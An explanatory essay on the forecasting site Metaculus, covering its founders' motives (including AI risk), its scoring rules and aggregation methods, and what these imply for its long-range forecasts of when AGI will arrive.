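# Metaculus and the Forecasting of AI Timelines

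## Why two physicists built a forecasting site

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and build a record of how their forecasts turned out. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin launched it in 2015 with the data scientist Max Wainwright. Each question comes with written conditions that will decide its answer, and users enter a probability, or a spread of probabilities over numbers or dates. The site combines these entries into one community forecast and scores each user when the outcome is clear. Most questions concern science, technology, health or geopolitics. The best known ask when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Writers on AI risk treat the community's date for AGI as evidence about how much time is left, though it is far from obvious how much they should rely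 on it.

### Questions, probabilities and prices

The simplest kind of question on Metaculus is binary, meaning its answer is Yes or No. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, which means settling it once the facts are known. One binary question given as an example in the site's FAQ was whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% before then, so the question resolved No.

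A forecaster answering a date question spreads probability over a range of dates. Someone might put 10% on the years before 2030, 40% on the 2030s and the remaining 50% on later years. The median date of that forecast, the point with half the probability on either side, is the end of 2039. A question on when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022. A date question can also resolve outside its range. One on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as "later than 29 March 2022" because the booster had not flown by that date, the last in the range.

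Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it, to a legal contract. If two careful readers can understand the criteria differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the community forecast will combine answers to two different questions. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annul it when events have made one of its assumptions false. Nobody is scored in either case. Clear criteria and these rules matter a good deal for questions about AGI because the term is so loosely defined.

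Aguirre (2016), in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, split forecast accuracy into calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0% or 100%. (Aguirre called this "resolution", which on Metaculus now means the settling of a question.) A person who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads has perfect calibration but no sharpness. Aguirre's opposite example was the people who felt sure they would win that month's $1.5 billion Powerball lottery, whose forecasts were as sharp as possible but terribly calibrated.

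Aguirre thought bad calibration was the more damaging of the two. An insurer doesn't know which customers will crash, but it can set sensible premiums if its accident rates are right. An investor weighing a start-up's small chance of success against a large payoff also needs accurate probabilities. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, a guest with Aguirre on Conn's (2017) *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*, pointed out that calibration is a property of a forecaster, not of a single forecast. If a forecaster says 90% and the event doesn't happen, the forecast was somewhat wrong, but only a long run of 90% forecasts can show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

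In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome. A share typically pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 55 cents can be read as a 55% chance. Metaculus instead asks each user for the probability directly. The company acknowledges in its FAQ that this approach has disadvantages as well as advantages, and it would like to see more prediction markets.

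The difference is large for events decades away. Suppose a trader believes that something has a 60% chance of happening within twenty years, and the share costs 55 cents. The expected gain is 9%, or less than half a percent a year. A savings account pays more, so the trader doesn't buy and the price doesn't move. A Metaculus user with the same belief can enter it as a forecast. But a user who has barely thought about the question can also enter one, and the only penalty is a bad score twenty years later.

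### Two motives

Aguirre explained his reasons in a 2016 email exchange with the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. The first motive came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he had helped found in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe. FLI needed some idea of how AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were likely to develop. It could have hired researchers to study this, but Aguirre wanted to try a platform that gathered predictions from many people and, given enough data, combined them into calibrated ones.

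AI was a particular motivation for the site. *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, Ronson's early interview with one of the founders, opens with his worry about an AI apocalypse and his puzzlement that so few people shared it. He blamed the lack of credible forecasts. Estimates for when powerful AI would arrive ranged from 10 or 15 years to 200, he told her, with no consensus. He also wanted better forecasts to guide spending. If an AI catastrophe is a tenth as likely as a climate catastrophe, he reasoned, it should get about a tenth of the money.

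The second motive came from physics. In 2006 Aguirre and the cosmologist Max Tegmark had started the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds research that ordinary agencies find too speculative. FQXi regularly had to judge how risky a proposal was and how much it would matter if it worked. Aguirre gave Hossenfelder an example from his own field. Some versions of cosmic inflation imply that our universe sits in a bubble among others, and a collision between bubbles might leave visible traces. Finding such traces would be a major discovery, but only some of the theories predict anything we could see. He thought the search deserved a few years of a graduate student's time, but certainly not a dedicated satellite. A forecast of the chance of success would give such judgements a firmer basis, whether for funding a $2 million experiment or choosing which of forty papers to read.

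Hossenfelder cared mostly about this second use. She thought physicists rely on habit and community norms when they decide which ideas deserve years of work. Money was unlikely to persuade them to judge their own research impartially, since the sums would have to match several years of grants. A public score might, because it is a kind of reputation.

Sources differ on when Metaculus was founded. Aguirre told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) that he started it at the same time as FLI, and Silicon Flatirons' biographical page *Anthony Aguirre* dates both to 2014. *Metaculus*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, gives November 2015. The earlier date probably refers to the idea and the later one to the website.

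Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist, was Aguirre's colleague at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and later moved to Yale. Metaculus introduces him in its FAQ as an expert on predictions that run from the milliseconds of high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the solar system. In 1997 he published a paper on the far future of the universe, and in 2014 he wrote one on high-frequency traders, who can make money almost all the time while winning only 51% of their trades. The law of large numbers makes this possible. If stakes are equal and trades are independent, the expected gain over ten thousand trades is 200 stakes, with a standard deviation of about 100, so a loss is still possible. Over a million trades, the expected gain is 20,000 stakes, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so a loss is practically impossible.

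Wainwright's role is less clear. Aguirre mentioned Laughlin but not Wainwright to Hossenfelder, and the company's FAQ traces the site to "two researcher scientists". Wainwright appears in lists of the founders as a data scientist, but those lists don't include what each founder did. He may have built much of the software, though this is a guess.

### The essay of January 2016

Aguirre's essay with the coin and the lottery appeared on FLI's website about two months after the launch. It is the fullest statement of what he hoped Metaculus would become.

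He begins by observing that people predict all the time and often do it well, as when they decide whether to jump a ravine or climb down. He uses eclipses as an example of near certainty, though he gives the date of the next American one as 14 August 2017 when it was 21 August. The problem he sees is that some experts won't give a number, which he illustrates with a short dialogue. A Concerned Scientist fears that rapid warming could turn Earth into another Venus, and an Unconcerned Expert replies that this isn't very likely. The scientist asks whether that means 0.0001%, 1% or 10%, and the expert repeats that it really isn't very likely.

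The highest of those numbers is a hundred thousand times the lowest. An answer that fits all of them doesn't help anyone divide a budget among the risks on Aguirre's list: runaway warming, accidental nuclear war, an engineered plague and a superintelligent AI.

He grants that the expert has an excuse. Small probabilities are hard to estimate because an unlikely event can usually come about in many ways, each of them obscure. His remedy is to take the event apart. For nuclear war he sketches one route through Estonia:

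1. Will there be significant protests by ethnic Russians in Estonia in the next five years?
2. If so, will NATO significantly increase its forces there?
3. If so, will ten or more demonstrators die?
4. If both the troops and the deaths come about, will the violence grow into a military conflict?

The list ends with "etc." before it gets to nuclear weapons, but the method is clear. The probability of the whole route is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the next steps given the first, and so on. In an example with invented figures, protests have a 20% chance, a build-up together with deaths has a 6% chance given protests, and a conflict has a 5% chance given all of that. The route as far as war then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.06%. A well-informed person can think about each of these factors, but can hardly do the same for "nuclear war" as a whole.

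Aguirre does not discuss some of the method's weaknesses. Errors multiply along with the probabilities, so if each of the three estimates is twice the true value, the product is eight times too high. The second and third questions are also related, since deaths among protesters would change the likelihood of NATO reinforcements, and forecasters who answer the two separately may miss that. The calculation also covers only one route, while the total risk is the sum over all routes, including those nobody thought of.

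Doing this for many events produces what he calls a probability map of a small part of the possible futures. He compares it to the maps of early explorers, which were full of errors and blank spaces, and says, without arguing for it, that "a flawed map is much better than no map". This seems right for a planner who would otherwise have nothing, but less clearly right for one who mistakes the flawed map for an accurate one.

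He thought such a map needed three things. The first was a lot of people, because no small group could even list the possibilities; Wikipedia, Quora and Reddit had shown that crowds will build such things for free. The second was a way to find the people who are good at predicting. The third was a system to collect the forecasts, combine them and correct their calibration, which was to be Metaculus. Speaking to Conn the next year, he used a simple calculation to connect the first two. The best 1% of 10,000 forecasters is a hundred people, whereas a lone forecaster has a one in a hundred chance of being that good.

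Metaculus never quite built the map. Aguirre told Hossenfelder that he planned contingent questions and Bayes nets, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. The site's closest feature is the conditional pair, which links two binary questions, a parent and a child. Users forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No, and administrators annul the forecast whose assumption turns out false. A chain like the Estonian one would require several conditional pairs.

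### What came before

Aguirre cited a precedent for the second ingredient, a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university teams forecast the answers to some 500 questions, such as whether a given leader would stay in office or which countries would be declared free of Ebola. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, won. Mellers and Tetlock picked out the top 2% of several thousand volunteers and called them superforecasters. In Scientific American, the project's researchers described spending four years and running dozens of experiments on how best to distil a crowd's wisdom about politics, with prediction markets as the standard to beat.

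Aguirre concluded in his essay that forecasting is a lasting skill that can be learned and detected, and that combined forecasts can be well calibrated even on complicated geopolitical questions. Metaculus adds in its FAQ that Tetlock's aggregated forecasts beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. But Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017) quotes Aguirre as doubting that Tetlock had any "secret sauce", though he thought Tetlock had done a good job.

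SciCast, which he left out of the essay, was closer to Metaculus in subject matter. George Mason University opened it in January 2014, also with IARPA money, to forecast science and technology. It used the economist Robin Hanson's idea for a combinatorial market, in which a trade on one question can depend on the answer to another. That is fairly close to Aguirre's map. SciCast lost its main funding in mid-2015 and went on hiatus a few months before Metaculus opened. I have found no sign that the founders of Metaculus saw their site as a successor to SciCast.

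Physicists founded Metaculus, one of the platforms that people consult about AI timelines. Good Judgment grew out of a project led by psychologists and political scientists. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which also hosts questions on AI, began as CSET-Foretell and then became INFER, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### The first questions, and what physics had to do with them

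The early questions reflect both motives. Aguirre told Hossenfelder that some covered self-driving cars, Go-playing AIs and nuclear fusion, while others covered Planet 9, tabletop quantum gravity, quantum cognition and the detection of gravitational waves. All were binary, and users could enter any probability from 1% to 99%. The community forecast was "just a straight median". A few extreme entries barely move a median, but it gives the best and worst forecasters equal weight. By 2017 the site had a second aggregate that gave more weight to users with better records.

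The AI questions made Aguirre uneasy in a way the others did not. He told Conn the founders had wondered what would happen if the forecasts became really trustworthy. If the site gave a high probability of superintelligence within ten years, he would want to think about how governments and companies might react before "shouting that information from the rooftops".

Aguirre uses the language of physics to explain forecasting, though physics may not account for the site's whole design. He told Conn that a prediction without a probability is as meaningless as an experimental measurement without an error bar. He explained eclipse and weather forecasts in the same terms. Both start from measured conditions and known laws, and a careful forecaster runs the calculation many times with slightly different starting points, then estimates the probabilities from the spread of results. The spread stays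 tiny for an eclipse, but the atmosphere is chaotic and magnifies small errors, so no model, however good, will forecast the weather a month ahead.

Aguirre also drew on laboratory measurement when he made the case for crowds to Ronson. Measurements contain noise, which averages out with more data, and systematic error, which is harder to deal with. If each forecaster's error consists of a shared bias *b* and independent noise with variance σ², the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*. Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. Aguirre's answer to the shared bias was to measure it. Of the events that users called 99% certain, he said, about 85 to 90% happened, and a site with enough data can correct for that overconfidence. However, the correction requires a stock of resolved questions of the same sort, and the arrival of AGI happens only once.

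Laughlin's work on trading may have shaped the site, but this is only an inference. A trader with a small edge over a million trades and a forecaster with a small edge over hundreds of questions benefit from the same statistics, but that similarity doesn't prove that one influenced the other. The evidence that forecasting skill lasts came from psychologists. Aguirre didn't claim that physicists forecast better than others. He told Conn that if asked how many citations a paper on black holes would collect, he would lose to someone who knew nothing about black holes but had counted citations. Physics clearly did supply the second motive, a good share of the first questions and a habit of attaching uncertainties to numbers.

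### From side project to company

Metaculus grew too large for its founders to run in their spare time. Gaia Dempsey, an augmented reality entrepreneur, joined in 2019 and became chief executive, as she told the podcast Global Guessing. In 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave the site about $300,000. In 2022 it received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a great deal of AI safety research. The FTX Future Fund added $20,000 that October, three weeks before FTX went bankrupt. Much of the money thus came from people who, like Aguirre, already took AI risk seriously, and that bears on who forecasts there and what they expect.

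In 2022, the year it passed a million predictions, Metaculus became a public-benefit corporation, a company whose charter binds it to stated public aims. Metaculus has three: developing forecasting as a field, helping organisations that serve the public make decisions, and widening access to forecasts. It must report on them every year. In 2024 Metaculus rewrote the website's code and released it as open source.

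Deger Turan took over as chief executive the same year. He came from the AI Objectives Institute, where he had been president, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*. An undated MATS page, *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, lists him as chief executive of Metaculus and a mentor for MATS's AI safety research programme. Silicon Flatirons' biographical page, also undated, names Aguirre as president of Metaculus.

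Under Turan, the site has turned towards forecasts by AI. In February 2026 it launched FutureEval, which continuously compares AI systems with the site's users and with a paid group of Pro Forecasters (Metaculus, 2026). The humans were ahead then, but the company projected that AI would pass the users by April 2026 and the Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. In 2017 Aguirre had told Conn that the site pooled people because they were "still the best prediction machines, by far". One tournament cannot confirm the company's projection, but that reason for pooling people is now weaker.

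When Filan asked how useful Metaculus had been to FLI, Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little". He said that once a question is exact enough to forecast, hardly any decision depends on whether the answer is 70% or 80%. In his view, the useful part is making the question exact, which means working out what one needs to know and wording it so that everyone reads it the same way. He allowed a few exceptions. Metaculus put the chance of war in Ukraine higher than most people did, and he believed that some people left the country because of the forecast. He also said that many in the AI community take the site's date for AGI seriously because of its track record, and that whether the date is 2030 or 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what AI safety researchers think about.

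## How forecasts are scored and combined

A Metaculus track record consists of scores, so its value as evidence depends on how the site calculates them. A second calculation combines many users' forecasts into one, and it produces the date that people quote for AGI. Both calculations suit questions that resolve within months. On a question that may stay open for decades, the scores give users little reason to work hard, and a small share of forecasters determines most of the combined forecast.

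### Why honesty needs the right formula

If a forecast's score were simply the probability it gave to the actual outcome, users could score better by misstating their beliefs. Under this rule, a user who said 80% would get 0.8 points if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a fair die, which has a 1/6 chance, or about 17%, of rolling a six. A user who says 17% gets 0.83 points on five rolls out of six and 0.17 on the other, an average of 0.72. A user who says 5% gets 0.95 points on five rolls and 0.05 on the other, an average of 0.80.

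The same flaw appears whenever the true probability is anything other than 50%. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average award is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This is a straight line in *q*, so forecasters earn the most on average by answering 0% when *p* is below 50% and 100% when it is above. A site that used this score would therefore collect many forecasts of 0% or 100% for uncertain events.

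A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when forecasters report what they believe. One example is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a forecast that a fair die will land on a given face, which has a probability of about 17%, the log score averages −0.45 if the forecast is 17%, −0.54 if it is 5% and −0.50 if it is 30%. Scores closer to zero are better, so the honest forecast does best. In general, if a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected log score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q*, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only where *q* equals *p*, which is where the expected score is highest.

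The Brier score is also proper. It is the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% adds an error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Most of the analyses of Metaculus cited below use the Brier score. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* gives the community forecast a score of 0.127 across all the binary questions it covers. A formula based only on how often earlier questions in the same category had resolved Yes scored 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%.

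Metaculus prefers the logarithm for its own scores because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, and it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. Suppose one user gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, though the second user thought the event ten times less likely. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Extra confidence in the correct outcome earns much less, since moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that happens raises the log score by only 0.009.

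### Baseline and Peer scores

Users found it odd that even a good log score was negative, so Metaculus rescales it. On a binary question the Baseline score is

100 × (log₂ *p* + 1),

where *p* is now the probability the user gave to the actual outcome. Saying 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. For a user who said 80% and was right, log₂ 0.8 is −0.322 and the score is +68. If the user was wrong, the actual outcome had only 20%, log₂ 0.2 is −2.322 and the score is −132. Both figures agree with the ones Metaculus publishes. Here is what a user who believes 80% can expect from entering various numbers:

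| Forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +15 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +24 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 95% | +93 | −332 | +8 |

Under a proper score, users score highest on average by entering the probability they believe, but small deviations make little difference. A user who believes 80% but enters 70% can expect to lose only about four points. The score therefore gives users a good reason not to exaggerate wildly, but only a weak one to work out whether the right number is 70% or 80%.

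The Baseline score also depends on how hard the questions are, since anyone can beat 50% on whether the sun will rise. The Peer score deals with this by comparing users with one another. It is 100 times the average difference between a user's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question. Suppose three users say 80%, 60% and 20%, and the answer is Yes. The first user's Peer score is

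100 × [ln(0.8/0.6) + ln(0.8/0.2)] / 2 = +83.7.

The other two get +40.5 and −124.2. The three scores add up to zero, as Peer scores on any question always do, because each difference between two users counts once for one and once against the other.

This makes the Peer score a fair way to rank users, but it is poor at measuring whether the crowd as a whole is accurate. If everyone forecasts the same badly wrong date for AGI, everyone gets a Peer score of zero. The Baseline score would show the error because it compares each forecast with a fixed standard.

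Metaculus adopted the two scores in November 2023. They replaced Metaculus Points, which had combined both kinds of comparison in one number. The part that compared users with each other grew in proportion to log(1 + *n*/20), where *n* is the number of forecasters, so it was 6.6 times as large with 1,900 forecasters as with 20. Tournaments had used a Relative score, which measured each user against the median of the others. The median was so hard to beat that most people scored below zero, which many found demoralising. Metaculus credits the forecaster Nuño Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score, whose average across forecasters is always zero.

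### Scoring a date

The log score must be adapted for questions about when something will happen, because any exact moment has a probability of zero. Metaculus uses the forecast's density, or probability per unit of time, at the date of resolution. For example, on a question with a range of a hundred years, scaled so that a flat forecast has a density of 1, a user who spreads 30% evenly over the decade in which the event happens has a density of 3 there. A user who spreads 5% evenly over that decade has a density of 0.5.

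The flat forecast has a Baseline score of zero. The worst possible score on a date question is −230, and the lowest density Metaculus allows is 0.01. These figures fit a score of 50 times the natural logarithm of the density, since 50 × ln 0.01 is about −230. On that scale the two users get about +55 and −35. Metaculus sets the lower limit by adding a flat layer of 0.01 to every density, so that nobody can lose an infinite number of points. It also caps the density at about 35. If the event falls outside the range, the site scores the question as a binary one, using the probability the user gave to "later than the last date".

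A forecast's score depends only on the height of its curve at the actual date, so a forecast that misses by a little scores no better than one that misses by a lot. Suppose the event happens at the start of 2040. One user had put all the probability they could between the starts of 2036 and 2038, and another had put it between the starts of 2060 and 2062. Both get the same very poor score because their forecasts have only the minimum density in 2040.

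The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, treats them differently. For each date *t*, take the probability *F*(*t*) that the forecast gave to the event happening by then. Compare it with 1 if the event had happened by then and with 0 if it had not, square the difference, and add up the squares over all dates:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1[*t* ≥ *y*])² d*t*,

where *y* is the actual date and the bracket is 1 when *t* has reached it and 0 before. This amounts to a Brier score for "will it happen by *t*?", added up over every possible *t*. Lower is better, and if *t* is in years, so is the answer. For someone who names one date with certainty, the CRPS is simply the number of years by which they missed. The user who favoured 2036 to 2038 gets 2.7 years, and the one who favoured 2060 to 2062 gets 20.7.

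Metaculus considered a score that depends on how far a forecast is from the outcome, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Many users it surveyed found it counterintuitive that the existing log score ignored this distance, but many also found the alternatives confusing for forecasts with two peaks. Opinion was fairly evenly split, and the site kept the log score. The CRPS seems to better reflect what matters to anyone planning around AGI, because if AGI arrives in 2040, a planner who expected it in 2037 will be much better prepared than one who expected it in 2061.

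### Every day counts

Users can change their forecasts at any time, and the site weights each one's score by how long it stood. Suppose a binary question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A user enters 40% on the second day, raises it to 70% on the third, leaves it there on the fourth and raises it to 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0 (because the user had not yet made a forecast), −32, +49, +49 and +68. The final score is the average of the five, +27.

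Scoring is less straightforward when a question resolves early. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. If the site averaged over only the days before resolution, early forecasts would make up a larger part of the score whenever the answer was Yes. Users could then raise their scores by starting near 100% and coming down later.

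Suppose that, in a two-year version, there is a 20% chance of a landing at the end of the first year and, failing that, a 20% chance at the end of the second. The honest forecast during the first year is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. Without a correction, the first-year forecast would make up the whole score after an early landing and half of it otherwise. The Yes outcomes would have a total weight of 0.2 + 0.16/2 = 0.28, and the No outcome would have a weight of 0.64/2 = 0.32. The user would get the best expected score by forecasting 0.28/0.60, or 47%, in the first year, which is eleven points too high.

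Metaculus prevents this through score truncation, which averages scores over the question's full scheduled life and counts the time after resolution as zero. Each day then has a weight that nobody can influence, and 36% is the best forecast again. However, people who were right early get oddly small scores. If a question scheduled to last eighty years resolves after fifteen, a user who scored +60 throughout those fifteen years receives 60 × 15/80, or about 11 points.

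### Waiting for the score

These rules work well enough on a question about next month's inflation figures, but they influence forecasters less on a question about AGI, which may stay open for decades.

The rules still reward honest forecasts from users who value a point in 2050 as much as a point today. Impatient users have an incentive to put too much probability on early dates. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in twenty-five, and values points 5% less for each year of waiting. The early points are then worth 0.77 of their full value and the late ones 0.28, so this person maximises the expected value of the score by giving the early date 74% instead of 50%. Probably very few people calculate like this, and nobody has shown that the incentive moves the forecasts.

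On long questions, motivating effort is a bigger problem than motivating honesty. If a user reads an important paper and updates a week before everyone else, and is 20 points better off for that week, this adds 1.6 points to their final score on a 90-day question but only 0.005 points on an eighty-year question. They receive those points only when the question closes, and Metaculus may no longer exist by then. Feedback is just as slow, since someone forecasting AGI may wait decades to learn how they did, while a weather forecaster can check yesterday's forecast every morning.

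Metaculus acknowledges that updating is a burden and that users may score poorly because they forgot to return to a question, not because their judgement was poor. It still averages scores over time because it wants forecasts to be up to date for readers. To partly address the problem, it automatically withdraws a forecast unless the user updates or confirms it. By default, this happens after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is nine days for a 90-day question or eight years for an 80-year one.

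Metaculus motivates people mainly through tournaments, which are sets of questions on one theme with a prize pool. Most of these questions have to resolve fairly soon so that the organisers can pay the winners. For example, someone interested in AGI might ask what score the best AI system will have on some test by December, and get an answer in January. Since March 2024, each user's share of the pool has been proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, so a user with twice another's sum wins four times as much. This formula favours people who forecast on every question and start early.

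Squaring also favours luck, because the average of a squared total is the square of the average total (the skill term) plus the total's variance (the luck term). For a user who gains 10 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 50, the skill term on a single question is 100 and the luck term is 2,500, so gambling can raise the expected result. Over a thousand independent questions, the skill term is 100 million and the luck term 2.5 million. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions. Questions about AI progress tend not to be independent, since one strong new model can settle several of them at once. The site can give less weight to highly correlated questions, but someone has to judge which ones are.

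Medals are meant to reward skill without money. Metaculus first ranked users for them by average Peer score, but the winners had forecast on fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it required thirty questions, the winners had barely more than thirty. It now averages over at least forty questions, counting any missing ones as zero, so a user with a single score of +60 averages 1.5. A correct forecast of AGI would also be weak evidence of skill, because a single success could be luck.

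Metaculus awards separate medals for long periods, so long-range questions count together. It has also suggested scoring only the forecast that stands when 10% of a question's lifetime has passed, so that people would not have to keep updating. Forecasters would still have to wait just as long for the outcome. Tournaments give quick feedback, but on different questions, and a person who is good at forecasting next quarter's test results may or may not be good at forecasting the 2040s.

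### From many forecasts to one

The community forecast on a binary question is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from 1 (the oldest) to *n* (the newest). Forecast number *i* gets a weight of exp(√*i* − √*n*), so the newest has a weight of 1 and older ones have less. The site then sorts the forecasts by probability, and the community forecast is the point with half the total weight on either side.

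With four users, the forecasts get about 14%, 21%, 28% and 37% of the weight, from oldest to newest. Suppose the users forecast 10%, 20%, 60% and 70% in that order. The first two forecasts have 35% of the weight and the third brings the total past half, to 63%, so the community forecast is 60%. If the same four people had forecast in the opposite order, it would be 20%. An ordinary median would be 40% in both cases.

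The effect is much stronger in a large crowd. On a question with 1,900 current forecasts, the forecast *k* places behind the newest has a weight close to exp(−*k*/87), where 87 is twice the square root of 1,900. The weight therefore halves about every 60 places. The weights add up to approximately 2(√*n* − 1), or 85, and the newest 59 forecasts make up half of that. The newest 190 carry 90% of the weight and the newest 370 carry 99%. The other 1,500 or so share the last 1%, and the oldest forecast has practically no influence.

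The figure of 1,900 forecasters counts everyone who has taken part, but it overstates how many determine the combined forecast. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is about 170. Because the number of forecasts that carry half the weight rises with the square root of the crowd, four times as many forecasters would only double the effective sample size.

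*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, points out that the weights depend on the order of the forecasts and not on their age. If sixty people update in the week after a striking AI release, their forecasts have half the weight by the end of that week, whether or not the other 1,840 forecasters have changed their minds. In a quiet period, the newest sixty forecasts might go back many months. People who update after exciting news could also differ from those who don't, and then the community forecast would move even if no one's opinion had changed much.

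Weighting by recency improved accuracy on questions that have resolved. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that, on 899 such questions, it cut the Brier score of a simple average of probabilities from 0.138 to 0.122. This makes sense when news keeps arriving until the answer is plain, since a forecast from last week can reflect news that one from last year could not. It is less clear how much the same weights help when the outcome may be twenty years off, because the latest news is then less informative about the answer, while most of the crowd's opinions still drop out of the calculation.

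### Combining whole distributions

A date question needs a different rule, because each user supplies a curve and not a single number. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study of forecasts made on Metaculus, describes the combined density as a weighted sum of the individual ones:

*f*(*t*) = π₁*f*₁(*t*) + π₂*f*₂(*t*) + … + π*ₘ* *fₘ*(*t*),

where the weights π add up to 1. For the community forecast they come from the same ordering by recency. The community's median date is the median of this combined curve, and it can differ a good deal from the median of the users' own median dates.

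The median date can also jump when the crowd splits into two camps. Suppose forecasters with 60% of the weight spread their probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032, and the rest spread theirs evenly from 2060 to 2100. The combined curve reaches 50% early in 2031. If the first camp's weight then falls to 45% because its members have forecast less recently, the curve reaches only 45% by the start of 2032, stays flat until 2060 and reaches 50% in 2063. The median moves by more than thirty years even though nobody has changed their forecast. Forecasts in real crowds are spread more smoothly, which reduces the effect, but the median can still move a long way when the combined curve is shallow around 50%.

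Averaging curves also usually produces a forecast that is wider than a typical individual forecast. The variance of the combined curve is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance between their means. If two people are each sure of the date to within a year but disagree by thirty years, their combined forecast looks very uncertain. Readers can't tell from a wide range alone whether individual users are unsure or disagree with each other.

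Changing how forecasts are weighted cannot remove the shared bias that Aguirre described to Ronson. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, most users in the study submitted probability curves with medians below the true figure.

### The hidden period

Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question opens, usually for two or three days but sometimes for weeks in tournaments. It does this to keep the first few forecasts from anchoring everyone else and to get users to think for themselves. The community forecast beats most individuals, so anyone could get a decent score by copying it. A bot that enters 50% until the community forecast appears and then copies it does badly during the hidden period, which lets the best forecasters build up a lead.

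Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast only temporarily, rather than for a question's whole life, because it aims both to reward accuracy and to give its partners and the public good forecasts while they are still useful. This compromise suits short questions best, since a three-day hidden period covers a tenth of a month-long question but only about 0.01% of an eighty-year one. Practically everyone who forecasts on a long AGI question can therefore see the crowd's forecast before entering their own.

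Metaculus can also calculate a "spot" score from the forecast standing when the community forecast appears. This measures independent judgement fairly directly and doesn't require forecasters to update. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), people who copy the average on many questions for a few extra points also tend not to come back and update.

### The Metaculus Prediction and its retirement

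In 2017 Metaculus introduced its second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which favoured users with better records. The aggregate also pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. If several people each reach 80% from different evidence, all the evidence together would justify more than 80%. The extra confidence would be a mistake if they had all read the same article. One common method of extremising raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, so 80% becomes 89%.

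The weights came from a reputation score. New users started at −0.5, and each resolved question raised or lowered their reputation depending on how many points they had won compared with others. The Metaculus employee's analysis used the same scores to test whether a small group of top forecasters could replace the crowd. It covered 1,033 binary questions with at least 50 forecasters each and recalculated the community forecast from only the best 5, 10 and so on up to 30 users.

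The elite forecasters never clearly beat the full crowd. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, their combined forecast was worse on average than that of the remaining forecasters. Removing the users with the lowest reputations also made the crowd's forecast slightly worse, perhaps because this mostly removed newcomers rather than bad forecasters. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the other methods in most comparisons, apparently because it favoured good forecasters without excluding the others. However, the analysis covered only binary questions, and its author suspected that the results might differ for questions about dates.

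The Metaculus Prediction was slightly more accurate than the community forecast, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event a probability of either 87.8% or 12.2% would average 0.107, while one who used 87.7% or 12.3% would average 0.108. Over a longer period the gap was somewhat wider, at 0.122 against 0.127 for all questions, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*.

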